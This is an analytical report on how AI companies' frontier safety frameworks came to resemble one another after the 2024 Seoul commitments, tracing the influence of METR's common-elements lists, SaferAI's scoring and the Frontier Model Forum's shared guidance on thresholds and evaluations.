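Six of the nine frameworks date from February 2025, and at least five of those came out in the eight days that ended with the opening of the Paris summit. Meta was first, on 3 February, according to the Longterm Wiki's copy of METR's index. xAI was last, and its release of a draft on the day of the deadline strongly suggests that it had run out of time. Eight days are 3 per cent of the period between the two summits, so if the nine companies had each chosen a date without regard to Paris, probably none would have published in those eight days. Google DeepMind, which had already published a framework, also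 released version 2.0 that month.

After the summit, almost no other companies published frameworks. By the middle of March, METR already listed at least eleven of the twelve frameworks it would list in December, so at most one new company published in the intervening nine months. The growth that Bengio and colleagues reported for 2025 therefore happened almost entirely within a few weeks.

### Would they have published anyway?

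The companies that signed were presumably the ones most willing to write a framework. Perhaps they would have written one even without the commitments, in which case signing reflected plans they already had.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, supports this objection. It published its policy in 2024 and signed the commitments months later, so signing them can't have led to the policy. Its list of dangers includes "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", the term OpenAI had taken from METR, so Magic had probably been reading METR's work or the first frameworks.

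But companies' existing plans don't explain why so many of them published in the same week. Anthropic's example and the British request of 2023 had not led Amazon, Meta or Microsoft to publish a full framework. All three then did so within about a week of one another, just before the deadline they had agreed to. Legal pressure doesn't explain the timing well, because the final EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 came later in 2025.

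Signing was also a weak sign of intent. The UK government's press release for the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes Inflection AI's co-founder Reid Hoffman as looking forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" in Paris. A year and a half later, Inflection had not published a framework.

Comparing signatories with companies that didn't sign doesn't settle whether the promise led companies to publish frameworks. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed, and neither had a framework by June 2026, but that fits both sides of the argument. The three Chinese companies that did sign (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI) hadn't published one by December 2025 either, so the promise made no visible difference among Chinese developers. Companies in the United States may have felt more pressure to keep it because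 more of the journalists, legislators and researchers who followed the commitments were watching them. If so, the promise was only part of the cause.

Some of the February frameworks would probably have appeared eventually, if only because laws now require large developers to write something similar. The Seoul commitments best explain their timing, and in Microsoft's case they seem to explain more than that. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) states that it "has its genesis in" the commitments. Microsoft kept that sentence when it revised the framework in February 2026, although by then it also had new laws to cite. OpenAI used the same title for its own second document in 2026.

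### Amazon's thresholds

The Seoul commitments don't contain some of the most distinctive terms in the frameworks that met their deadline. Amazon's framework is built around "Critical Capability Thresholds", and Amazon will not release a model that reaches one until it has added safeguards. Google DeepMind had been using "Critical Capability Levels" since May 2024, and Anthropic had adopted "Capability Thresholds" in version 2.0 of its policy that October. The commitments mention both thresholds and capabilities but never combine them into a single term, and they don't use the word "critical".

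Amazon's phrase seems to combine DeepMind's adjective with Anthropic's noun, and the thresholds themselves are familiar too. There are three, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and automated AI research. A model reaches the weapons threshold if it would let a non-expert in the subject "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon, with help beyond what public research or an internet search could give. Anthropic's corresponding threshold covers people with basic technical backgrounds, and its first policy also compared a model's help with that of search engines.

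Amazon credits neither company. It thanks METR for feedback during drafting, and it cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic and Google, when describing uplift studies and safeguards evaluations. (An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model.) METR used "capability thresholds" as a general name for this part of a framework in August 2024, two months before Anthropic's version 2.0. Amazon could therefore have taken the term from METR without anyone at Amazon reading Anthropic's policy.

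"Critical" is harder to explain that way, and DeepMind is the most likely source, though it is also an ordinary word for a dangerous level of something. Amazon describes industry forums as a chance "to adopt recommendations from other leading companies", which is the closest it comes to admitting that it borrows from rivals. It also had a private channel to Anthropic, in which it had invested billions of dollars. Amazon probably took its vocabulary from the earlier frameworks, but with so many intermediaries it's difficult to say from which one, or how directly.

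### Microsoft's scale

The case for direct borrowing is better at Microsoft. Its framework resembles OpenAI's first one in several ways at once.

| Feature | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | Low, medium, high, critical | None specified |
| Scoring | Before and after safeguards | Before and after safeguards | Residual risk against a threshold |
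| Condition for release | Medium or below after safeguards | Medium or below after safeguards | Residual risk below the threshold |
| Dangers | Weapons, cybersecurity, autonomy, persuasion | Weapons, cyber operations, autonomy | None named |
| When development must stop | Risk still above high after safeguards | Any risk that Microsoft can't sufficiently mitigate | Risk that safeguards can't keep below the threshold |

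Each match could have arisen without direct borrowing. The four grades are common in computer security, and auditors have long distinguished the risk in an activity before controls from the risk that remains after them. Together the matches are stronger evidence of borrowing, because neither practice requires medium to be the highest level fit for release.

The definitions are also similar. At the high level, both companies include helping an expert with a novel weapon and helping a less skilled person. At the critical level, both refer to an expert developing a "highly dangerous novel threat", a phrase OpenAI had used since 2023. Unlike OpenAI's framework, Microsoft's has no persuasion category and begins with benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering. Microsoft tests for dangerous capabilities only if a model does unusually well on these benchmarks.

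Microsoft doesn't name OpenAI as a source. For security practices it cites US government standards, RAND's report on protecting model weights and the Frontier Model Forum. But AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023) describes a joint Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board that reviewed frontier models before release, so Microsoft's staff may well have known OpenAI's scale from using it. Some of the thinking behind the scale could also have come from Microsoft, even if the wording came from OpenAI.

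Microsoft would pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently mitigate, which is roughly what paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments requires. OpenAI, by contrast, would go on developing a model still rated high. So Microsoft seems to have adapted OpenAI's scale to fit a promise Microsoft had made in Seoul.

OpenAI reduced its scale to two thresholds, High and Critical, in April 2025, but Microsoft did not follow and still had all four levels in the February 2026 revision of its framework.

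### Where the Seoul text came from

British and Korean officials based the Seoul commitments on more than the first three frameworks, so companies that followed the commitments were not just unknowingly copying Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. According to the press release, the commitments build on agreements made at Bletchley, the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in July 2023, and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The list of good practices in the introduction to the Seoul commitments, from red-teaming to labelling AI-generated material, follows the White House commitments almost item by item.

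The eight paragraphs of the Seoul commitments most closely resemble the UK paper of October 2023, whose chapter on capability scaling covered much the same steps in a similar order. The British government wrote that paper and co-hosted the Seoul summit, so its officials probably reused their own outline. That outline drew partly on Anthropic's policy and, through it, on METR's ideas. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes OpenAI's framework as structurally similar to METR's proposal too. A company that followed the Seoul text was therefore indirectly following METR at least as much as it was following any rival.

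Some of the text has no obvious source in the first frameworks. For example, none of the three companies had promised to consult its home government when setting thresholds. The word "intolerable" may come from British safety regulation, which has long sorted industrial risks by whether society should tolerate them.

The people involved nonetheless saw the first frameworks as examples for the other companies to follow. According to the press release, only companies that had not "done so already" needed to produce new frameworks. In the same release, OpenAI's Anna Makanju hoped the commitments would spread safety practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year", and METR's founder Beth Barnes welcomed the agreement on red lines.

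The Seoul commitments offered later companies an outline: thresholds, tests, safeguards and a point at which to stop. Some filled it in according to their own concerns. In the press release, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, praised attention to misinformation, data security and bias, and asked companies to prioritise the risks "most likely to create problems". Nine months later, Cohere's framework covered malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and had no threshold for weapons of mass destruction. G42 had help from a consultant, SaferAI, the organisation behind the scoring study by Stelling and colleagues. SaferAI co-wrote G42's framework, according to the talk *The EU Code of Practice* by SaferAI's founder, Campos (2025).

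Most of the others settled on much the same biological danger, although the Seoul text never mentions biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) describes the published thresholds as typically "slight variations" on a single threshold, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. Companies must have found that threshold in the earlier frameworks, in the advice of bodies such as METR and the Forum, or in the research that all of these drew on.

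## METR's lists of common elements and what the counts show

In August 2024 METR published a list of what the first three frameworks had in common. At the time, twelve of the sixteen original Seoul signatories still had to publish a framework, so the list could have given them an outline. METR has updated the list at least three times since, and in the later editions it counts how many of the listed features each company's framework has.

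### Four editions

The first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had eight headings, with excerpts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under each. METR printed the first four paragraphs of the Seoul commitments at the front and presented the three companies' frameworks as existing examples of what those paragraphs describe. In November 2024, METR kept the headings and added excerpts from version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy.

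By March 2025 there were twelve frameworks. METR checked whether the nine new ones had the same features and published the results in a table. It also split the heading on when a company would stop into halting deployment and halting development, which brought the list to nine elements. METR renamed another heading, "covered threat models", to "capability thresholds". Anthropic's first policy and DeepMind's first framework had already used that phrase, in passages METR had quoted, so a company that took it from METR was indirectly using Anthropic's and DeepMind's term.

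METR released the edition with the latest count on 9 December 2025. It covers the same twelve companies and adds matching passages from the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53. METR described the edition as "descriptive, not prescriptive" and warned that it may have overlooked relevant passages.

Full capability elicitation, one of the nine elements, means testing a model in a way that brings out everything it can do. If a tester asks a model how to grow a dangerous virus and it refuses, it scores zero, although it may be able to answer. The company therefore tests a version that doesn't refuse, gives it useful tools and perhaps trains it further on the task. OpenAI's framework treats even the result of such a test as a lower bound on what the model can do.

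### A list drawn from three frameworks

METR chose the elements because Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all had them, so those three companies' perfect scores are not evidence that frameworks converge. Elicitation appears in seven of the twelve frameworks, but in only four of the nine from outside those companies.

The method also left out elements that differed among the first three frameworks, such as Anthropic's safety levels and OpenAI's persuasion category. It can't detect similarities among the later frameworks that the first three don't share. For example, Cohere and Nvidia both cover unlawful discrimination, which METR recorded in a separate table of risks but didn't include in either company's count of common elements. The counts therefore measure how closely the later frameworks resemble the first three, rather than how alike all twelve are.

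The comparison is fairer for the nine later frameworks, because METR had fixed most of the list before it read them. The exception is that METR separated halting deployment from halting development when it already had all twelve documents. In December, six of the nine had a condition for halting deployment and five had one for halting development. If METR had kept a single heading, it would have counted eight companies by accepting either condition, or three by requiring both.

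### The nine later frameworks beside the Seoul text

The table gives the December 2025 counts for the nine later frameworks and the paragraphs of the Seoul commitments closest to each element.

| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 9 | Frameworks without it | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | 9 | None | Required (III) |
| Accountability | 9 | None | Loosely covered (VI to VIII) |
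| Updating the policy | 9 | None | Loosely covered (V) |
| Model weight security | 8 | Naver | Required for unreleased weights (III) |
| Capability thresholds | 6 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia | Thresholds required, but not necessarily of capability (II) |
| Halting deployment | 6 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia | Required (IV) |
| Evaluation timing | 6 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI | Before release, and otherwise "as appropriate" (I) |
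| Halting development | 5 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI | Required (IV) |
| Full capability elicitation | 4 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | Not mentioned |

If companies had used the Seoul text as their outline, the elements it requires should be the most common, but on average they are not. The five required elements appear in a mean of 6.8 of the nine frameworks, and the four that the text mentions loosely or not at all appear in 7. The most and least common elements do fit the expectation. Every company has deployment safeguards, which the text requires, and the rarest element is elicitation, which it never mentions. But three companies have no capability thresholds, and only Meta, G42 and Microsoft have conditions for halting both development and deployment, although paragraph IV covers both.

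A company can leave out capability thresholds without breaking its Seoul commitments if it defines its thresholds in some other way, but the missing halting conditions are harder to excuse.

The difficulty of each commitment may explain the order better than the Seoul text does. A company gives up little by promising to update a document or writing down who is in charge, but much more by promising to stop developing a model. Good elicitation also takes time and skilled staff. If so, companies that faced the same promise adopted the easier parts first, which they could have done without looking at one another's frameworks.

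### How little nine cases can prove

Magic and xAI account for the difference between the six frameworks with thresholds and the four with elicitation. xAI's place among the six is disputable. Its draft of February 2025 gave example limits for performance on tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, such as 15 per cent on a virology test. The final version, released that August, dropped the draft's capability thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, who scored all twelve frameworks. METR still counted xAI. The final text does contain numerical limits, but the one for biology and chemistry is for how often the model answers forbidden questions (fewer than one in 20), which measures its safeguards rather than its abilities.

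Some of METR's other entries are based on only a brief mention. METR counts Nvidia as having a condition for halting development because its framework mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Meta gets the same single mark for a detailed procedure, under which it would stop work on a model that uniquely enabled a catastrophic attack and look for further safeguards.

The nine companies are also not independent cases, so Galton's problem applies again. They signed the same commitments, read the same earlier frameworks and sometimes had the same advisers. Their frameworks were nearly all the later ones in existence, so no larger sample was available to settle the matter.

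A single mark can also hide good evidence of borrowing. Naver gets one for evaluation timing because its framework aims to test systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, with computing power as a possible indicator. DeepMind had announced a timetable with the same two numbers in May 2024, shortly before Naver published, whereas Anthropic's figure was fourfold. Naver most likely took its numbers from DeepMind, directly or through someone who had read DeepMind's framework. Magic gets the same mark for a quite different commitment, to put a full testing programme in place once its models pass 50 per cent on a coding benchmark.

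Microsoft's framework otherwise resembles OpenAI's, but its testing rules look closer to Anthropic's. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy called for new testing after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements, and Microsoft tests at least every six months for the same reason. Six months is a common interval, but the wording is also similar. Anthropic wanted its testers to have enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers", and four months later Microsoft wrote that resources for elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors" in its threat models. Two drafters would be unlikely to choose "extrapolate" independently, so Microsoft probably also drew on Anthropic's policy or on some text that both companies used.

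### Did the list become a template?

Companies that wrote their frameworks after August 2024 could have used METR's list, but their frameworks contain hardly more of its elements than two from around the time the list first appeared. Magic had published its policy by the first edition, which mentions it in a footnote, and Naver's framework dates from the same summer. In the March 2025 edition, METR found seven of the nine elements in Magic's framework and five in Naver's, an average of 6. The seven companies that published later averaged 6.4. Elicitation is the one element that might have spread through the list, since neither Magic nor Naver had it and four of the seven later companies did. Those four could also have found it in the first three frameworks.

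Revisions offer another test. If companies treated METR's table as a checklist, they should have filled their gaps once METR had published it. In March, the nine later frameworks had 24 gaps out of a possible 81. By December METR had filled six of these and opened a new one:

- Cohere gained deployment safeguards.
- Meta gained evaluation timing.
- Nvidia gained accountability and halting development.
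- xAI gained accountability and halting deployment, but lost evaluation timing.

Most of this apparent progress seems to come from METR rereading the same documents. The December edition still quotes Cohere's framework as "the first published version" and Meta's as the "first iteration", so apparently neither had changed. Nvidia's looks unchanged too, though this is less certain. Only xAI had clearly rewritten its document, about three months later than promised. The new version gained two elements and lost one, and it dropped the draft's capability thresholds, which a company working through METR's list would have had good reason to keep.

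No company that lacked thresholds or elicitation in March had added them by December. This is weak evidence that companies didn't use the list as a template for revisions, because a company that hasn't revised its framework has had no chance to follow the list. It is also little evidence about the first versions, since companies could have consulted METR's 2024 editions when writing them.

METR has since written a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is a sample policy for an imaginary developer with placeholders for a company to fill in. METR put it in the public domain and offers it as an editable file. It mainly follows the EU Code of Practice, and secondarily the common elements. All twelve companies had published their frameworks by the time this version appeared in August 2025, so it could only influence revisions and first frameworks from other companies.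 It isn't clear whether anyone has used it.

If a company copied METR's sample policy, its own framework would probably show it. In the sample policy, a model reaches the cyberattack tier if it can solve, half the time, problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For chemical and biological weapons, METR assumes that a model has reached the tier if it does about as well on the relevant tests as certain models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose developers had already adopted precautions against that risk. A company that adopted this clause would be relying on its competitors' judgement about when a model becomes dangerous, even if it had never read their frameworks.

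### METR as an adviser

METR also influences frameworks by advising the people who write them. At least four of the twelve companies, Anthropic, DeepMind, Amazon and G42, have publicly thanked or credited it for such help. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, describes its framework as built "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". Its press release also credits both organisations with supporting the work.

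G42's framework has all nine elements and Amazon's has eight. The other seven later frameworks average 6.4 in the December count. Advice from METR could explain the difference, but Meta's and Microsoft's frameworks also have all nine, and neither company is among the four that credit METR.

The link looks closest for elicitation, on which METR had published research in March 2024. Like G42 and Amazon, Meta has worked with METR, which lists it among five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. Four of the nine later companies have frameworks that include elicitation, and these three are among them. If ties to METR made no difference, the chance that all three would be in that group of four is 4 in 84, or about 5 per cent.

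That figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the pattern stands out only after one has seen the table, and other companies may have had private contact with METR. METR also doesn't date its work with Meta, which may have come after Meta's framework. Without Meta, the same calculation gives 17 per cent, which is unremarkable. Large companies might also be more likely to work with METR and more able to pay for elicitation.

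METR's influence as an adviser is hard to separate from its summary's influence as a template, because METR advised some of the companies whose frameworks it later summarised, and the next group of drafters could read that summary. It now also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, so its ideas may reach companies through a regulator. METR relies for its research on access to models from the companies it has worked with, which is a reason to compare its counts with a harsher reader's judgement.

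### SaferAI's scores and the missing good practice

In its study, SaferAI judged the frameworks more harshly because it scored how firm and detailed each commitment was. A commitment worded "we will" earned more than one worded "we may consider". On each of the 65 criteria, a framework got 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 25 per cent for a partial treatment, 50 per cent for a moderate one and up to 100 per cent.

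| Company | METR's elements, December 2025, out of 9 | SaferAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 (by construction) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 (by construction) | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 (by construction) | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

Microsoft's framework has every element on METR's list but gets less than a fifth of the available marks from SaferAI. Companies have adopted the common headings much more widely than the detailed commitments that could go under them.

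Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing provision for every criterion. For example, if company A scored 75 and 10 on two equally weighted criteria and company B scored 10 and 50, their averages would be 42.5 and 30. A third company that copied A on the first criterion and B on the second would average 62.5. Across the study's actual criteria and all twelve companies, the combined framework scores 54 per cent, three times the median of 18 and well above Anthropic's 34.

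If companies had widely copied one another's good practice, strong provisions would have spread and companies' scores would be much closer to the 54 per cent. Some provisions that did not spread would have been easy to copy. Anthropic's policy has named an officer responsible for it since 2023, and SaferAI gave Anthropic 75 per cent for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk. The median company got 0. Creating such a post requires no new science, and every rival could read about it. In governance as a whole, a company that copied the best provisions would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20.

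The gap is compatible with companies borrowing a scale or a list of dangers but leaving out the demanding clauses, as several of the later companies seem to have done. SaferAI scored only the frameworks, so a company may have copied a practice without writing it down there. Some companies also had little time to learn from the others, because they published within days of each other in February 2025 and hadn't revised their documents since.

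Some of the gap also arises because taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion captures overly generous scoring as well as real differences. If all twelve frameworks were equally good and the scorers gave each of them 10 or 25 at random, the average would be 17.5, close to the real median. But almost every criterion would have at least one 25, so the imaginary best framework would score about 25. Uncertainty of that size therefore can't account for a score of 54.

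The weights are a matter of judgement too. SaferAI gave a quarter of the marks each to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance, and weighted the criteria within each area by how important it thought they were. Adding up the marks also assumes that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, so that good governance could offset vague thresholds. Someone who thinks thresholds are indispensable wouldn't accept that assumption.

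Leaving governance out altogether puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, by about 33 per cent to 29, so the order at the top depends on how governance is treated. The median falls to about 16 per cent and the best possible combination to about 47, but the best combination is still nearly three times the median.

G42 would drop from third place to fifth. Its governance score was the second highest of the twelve. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, so it was scoring its own work against its own idea of good risk management. An adviser can evidently bring a company closer to the adviser's standard, though G42 still scored only 24 per cent.

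## The Frontier Model Forum's shared guidance

METR and SaferAI advise AI companies from outside, whereas the Frontier Model Forum belongs to the companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it on 26 July 2023, nearly two months before the first framework. In their joint announcement, which Anthropic published as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), they said the Forum would use its members' expertise to develop tests and a public library of solutions in support of industry standards. On 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul commitments, the Forum announced that Amazon and Meta were joining. All six companies had a seat on the board in December 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), and the Forum has apparently announced no change since.

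The Forum publishes its papers under its own name but takes much of their content from its member companies. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (31 July 2024) describes a planned series on evaluations based on interviews and workshops with the companies' safety experts. For its papers on biology, the Forum also held regular meetings that included outside biosafety experts.

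### What the Forum recommends

On 8 November 2024, the Forum published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which outlines a whole framework. Under this outline, a company should identify severe risks, set thresholds, assess its models against them, plan safeguards for each threshold, and state who is accountable and how it will update the framework. The Forum drew these components from the Seoul commitments, its members' published frameworks and expert advice. It matched each component to paragraphs of the Seoul text and referred readers to METR's list of common elements for examples.

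Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks three months later, so they could have worked from this outline. The Forum's more detailed reports came too late to shape any member's first version:

- The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), on testing, dates from 22 April.
- The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) followed on 18 June.
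- *Frontier Mitigations*, on safeguards, came out on 30 June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page.
- The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) appeared on 4 August, and a report on managing cyber risks on 13 February 2026.

The April report divides tests into three kinds, which a company might use in turn. To find out whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company can start by comparing the model's scores on biology benchmarks with those of an older model that it judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the company may need no further tests. Otherwise, it tests whether the model can get novices past bottlenecks, which are skills that experts think novices lack, such as working in a wet lab. If it can, the company can simulate part of the attack. Novices attempt a harmless version of the steps with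 and without the model, and the company compares their success rates.

The Frontier Model Forum called its report a "snapshot of current practices", mainly those of its members. One such practice is to use quick benchmarks to decide which models need the full tests, as Microsoft's framework had done since February. Benchmark comparisons take days, while bottleneck tests take up to a couple of weeks. Simulations require so many resources that the Forum doubts companies can run them for every model.

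### Tracing the novice threshold

On 12 May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described an "emerging consensus" on a "non-expert uplift" threshold for biology. A model reaches this threshold if it gives non-experts significant help towards a biological weapon. The Forum printed its members' thresholds in an appendix, so this is the easiest of its recommendations to trace.

| Member | First framework with a version of the threshold | Who gets the help, as of May 2025 | How much help |
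|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | "Low-resourced actor" | "Significantly assist" |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | People with "basic STEM backgrounds" | "Significantly assist" |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors" | Enough to succeed at complex laboratory work |
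| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | "Medium-skilled actor", for a known threat | "Meaningful uplift" |
| Amazon | About 9 February 2025 | "Non-subject matter expert" | "Material uplift" |

All six members had the threshold before the Forum recommended it, and OpenAI had it first. The Forum was therefore reporting an existing agreement, though it slightly overstated how close that agreement was. It wrote that every threshold calls for "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, but the two Meta scenarios in its appendix contain none of these words. DeepMind's threshold also differs because it refers to an actor's resources rather than expertise. A trained virologist working alone in a garage could count as a low-resourced actor under DeepMind's threshold, but not as a non-expert under Amazon's.

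It's hard to find a company that adopted the Forum's threshold afterwards. DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025 and extended its own threshold to "low to medium resourced actors", which is no closer to the Forum's wording. OpenAI's 2026 framework reused the company's own definition of a novice. Among non-members, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia still had no capability thresholds in December 2025.

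The discussions behind the paper may have mattered more than the paper itself. The Forum's biology meetings contributed to a December 2024 paper, so experts were already meeting before Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks. But those three companies could also have found the threshold in the public frameworks of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

### A template that members help to write

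Meta's approach to thresholds became part of the Forum's shared guidance. In November 2024 the Forum had planned to compare capability thresholds with two alternatives, limits on computing power and numerical estimates of risk. In its framework of 3 February 2025, Meta instead started from the outcomes it wanted to prevent and asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to bring them about.

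Four days after Meta's announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) cited it and added "outcome-based thresholds" to the Forum's list of options. The Forum had probably heard about Meta's approach in advance, since four days is little time to revise a paper on behalf of six companies. By May the Forum was describing the shared biology threshold as "capability or outcome-based".

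The Forum is hard to classify because its papers are templates, but much of their content comes from the companies whose frameworks look alike. In a hypothetical case, a biologist from OpenAI explains a threshold at a working-group meeting, and an Amazon employee puts it into Amazon's draft. The Forum then publishes a paper noting that both companies use the threshold, and Cohere adopts it from the paper. Amazon has borrowed from OpenAI, while Cohere has followed a template. An outsider who reads the three frameworks and the paper can't tell that Amazon and Cohere got the threshold in different ways, because the meeting left no public record.

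Companies' own credits don't help much here, since Amazon and Microsoft cite the Forum on other subjects but not for their thresholds.

The members also have a formal agreement, signed in March 2025, that lets them share information privately. It covers vulnerabilities, such as ways to get round a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern", including help with weapons or cyberattacks. If Google found that a model was unexpectedly good at troubleshooting work with viruses, for instance, it could warn the other five companies through the Forum.

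The agreement came after all six members' first frameworks, so it can't explain why those were alike. It could make later revisions more alike, since companies that hear about the same dangers may change their thresholds in the same way. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published recommendations on this kind of sharing, which it said serves a different purpose from incident reporting and incident response.

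### Members and non-members

Of the twelve companies with frameworks, six are Forum members and six (Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI) are not. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have all nine of METR's elements by construction. The other three members, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, average 8.7 elements, against 6 for the non-members. All three have capability thresholds, compared with three of the six non-members, though it is doubtful whether xAI should count among those. On SaferAI's stricter scoring the gap is smaller, at 19 per cent to 14.

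Members would probably be ahead of non-members even if the Forum had never published anything. The Forum admits only companies that can build or deploy frontier models at scale and can show a record of safety through documentation, review processes and research. A company that already documents its safety work will find it easier to write a good framework. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had also answered the British government's 2023 request for safety policies, so they had been describing their practices in public for more than a year before they wrote their frameworks. None of the six non-members had received that request. Large developers can also afford more safety staff and lawyers, and they attract more attention from legislators and journalists.

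Size isn't the whole explanation. Nvidia is one of the largest companies in the world but has only five of the elements, though it may have less reason to write detailed rules for its models because it makes most of its money from chips. G42 has all nine elements without belonging to the Forum, so a company can get the same outline from other advisers. Microsoft, a founding member, went more than eighteen months without publishing a framework, until the Seoul deadline arrived, so membership didn't get it to publish, though it may have affected what the company wrote.

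### Recording what members already do

Because the Forum relies on its members for expertise, it may end up recommending whatever they already do. In its November 2024 outline, it suggested that companies might reassess risks after every "2x, 4x, or 6x increase in capabilities", without saying which interval was best. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, respectively, had chosen those intervals in their first frameworks, although they measured computing power rather than capabilities.

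The Forum's list of dangers also followed its members' frameworks. In November 2024 it named weapons and cyberattacks as risks that every framework should cover, and saw no broad consensus on adding others, such as increasingly autonomous systems. Microsoft then published a framework that covered autonomy, and Amazon published one that covered automated AI research. By June 2025 the Forum said consensus was emerging on autonomous behaviour, including automated AI research.

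The June report describes the different baselines that members use to measure how much a model helps, but it does not choose between them. As of that report, Anthropic compared a model with the resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft with whatever else was available at the time. The choice can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. Suppose a novice has a 10 per cent chance of completing a dangerous step with the tools of 2021, 30 per cent with today's tools and 35 per cent with a new model. The new model adds 25 percentage points measured against 2021, but only 5 measured against today. If the baseline moves with the available tools, five models in a row could each add 5 points, taking the novice from 10 per cent to 35, without any of them looking dangerous. The Forum calls this "risk creep". It also says a fixed baseline could hold back a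 careful developer while others release models with weaker safeguards.

The Forum doesn't seem to have responded to the criticism that industry guidance merely records industry practice, but it partly concedes the point in its June report. It wrote that developers can be open about their thresholds, while decisions about how much risk is acceptable need public debate, and it invited outside researchers to comment. Recording existing practice helps a company writing its first framework compare the options, but gives companies that already have frameworks little reason to strengthen them.

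Critics have mostly criticized self-regulation in general rather than the Forum's papers. Their complaints increased in September 2026, when three of the Forum's four founders were planning another body. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on common standards with its rivals (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies based the plan on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers were still unclear.

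Stan listed Bill Gates and Nick Clegg among recent critics of self-regulation. Clegg, then a Meta executive, had welcomed the company's entry into the Forum in 2024 as a way of "identifying and sharing best practices", according to MediaPost's *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety*. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that such bodies solve the problem of governing AI, since companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution in response to public worry. This remark comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

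According to 李, the new authority's possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, but the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list. If either becomes an adviser, the companies' next shared standards may draw as much on METR's original proposal as their first frameworks did.

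## Clauses about what competitors do

Much of what the frameworks share also appears in the Seoul commitments or in papers from METR and the Frontier Model Forum, which makes direct borrowing hard to prove. Clauses about competitors are a better test of borrowing, because they are neither part of the Seoul commitments nor among the nine elements in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Some of these clauses let a company relax its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, while others oblige it to catch up with a rival that does better. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all reserved some freedom to do less if their rivals did less.

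### From rogue states to ordinary rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic ruled out lowering a model's safety level on the grounds that other companies' language models were dangerous too, since that could start a "race to the bottom". The levels depended on how much danger a model added to existing risks, so a model's level could fall for other reasons, such as better defences against biological weapons.

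It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency". If a clearly bad actor such as a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. The exception didn't cover a competitor that merely cut corners. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policies with government guidance, describes it as a "narrow case".

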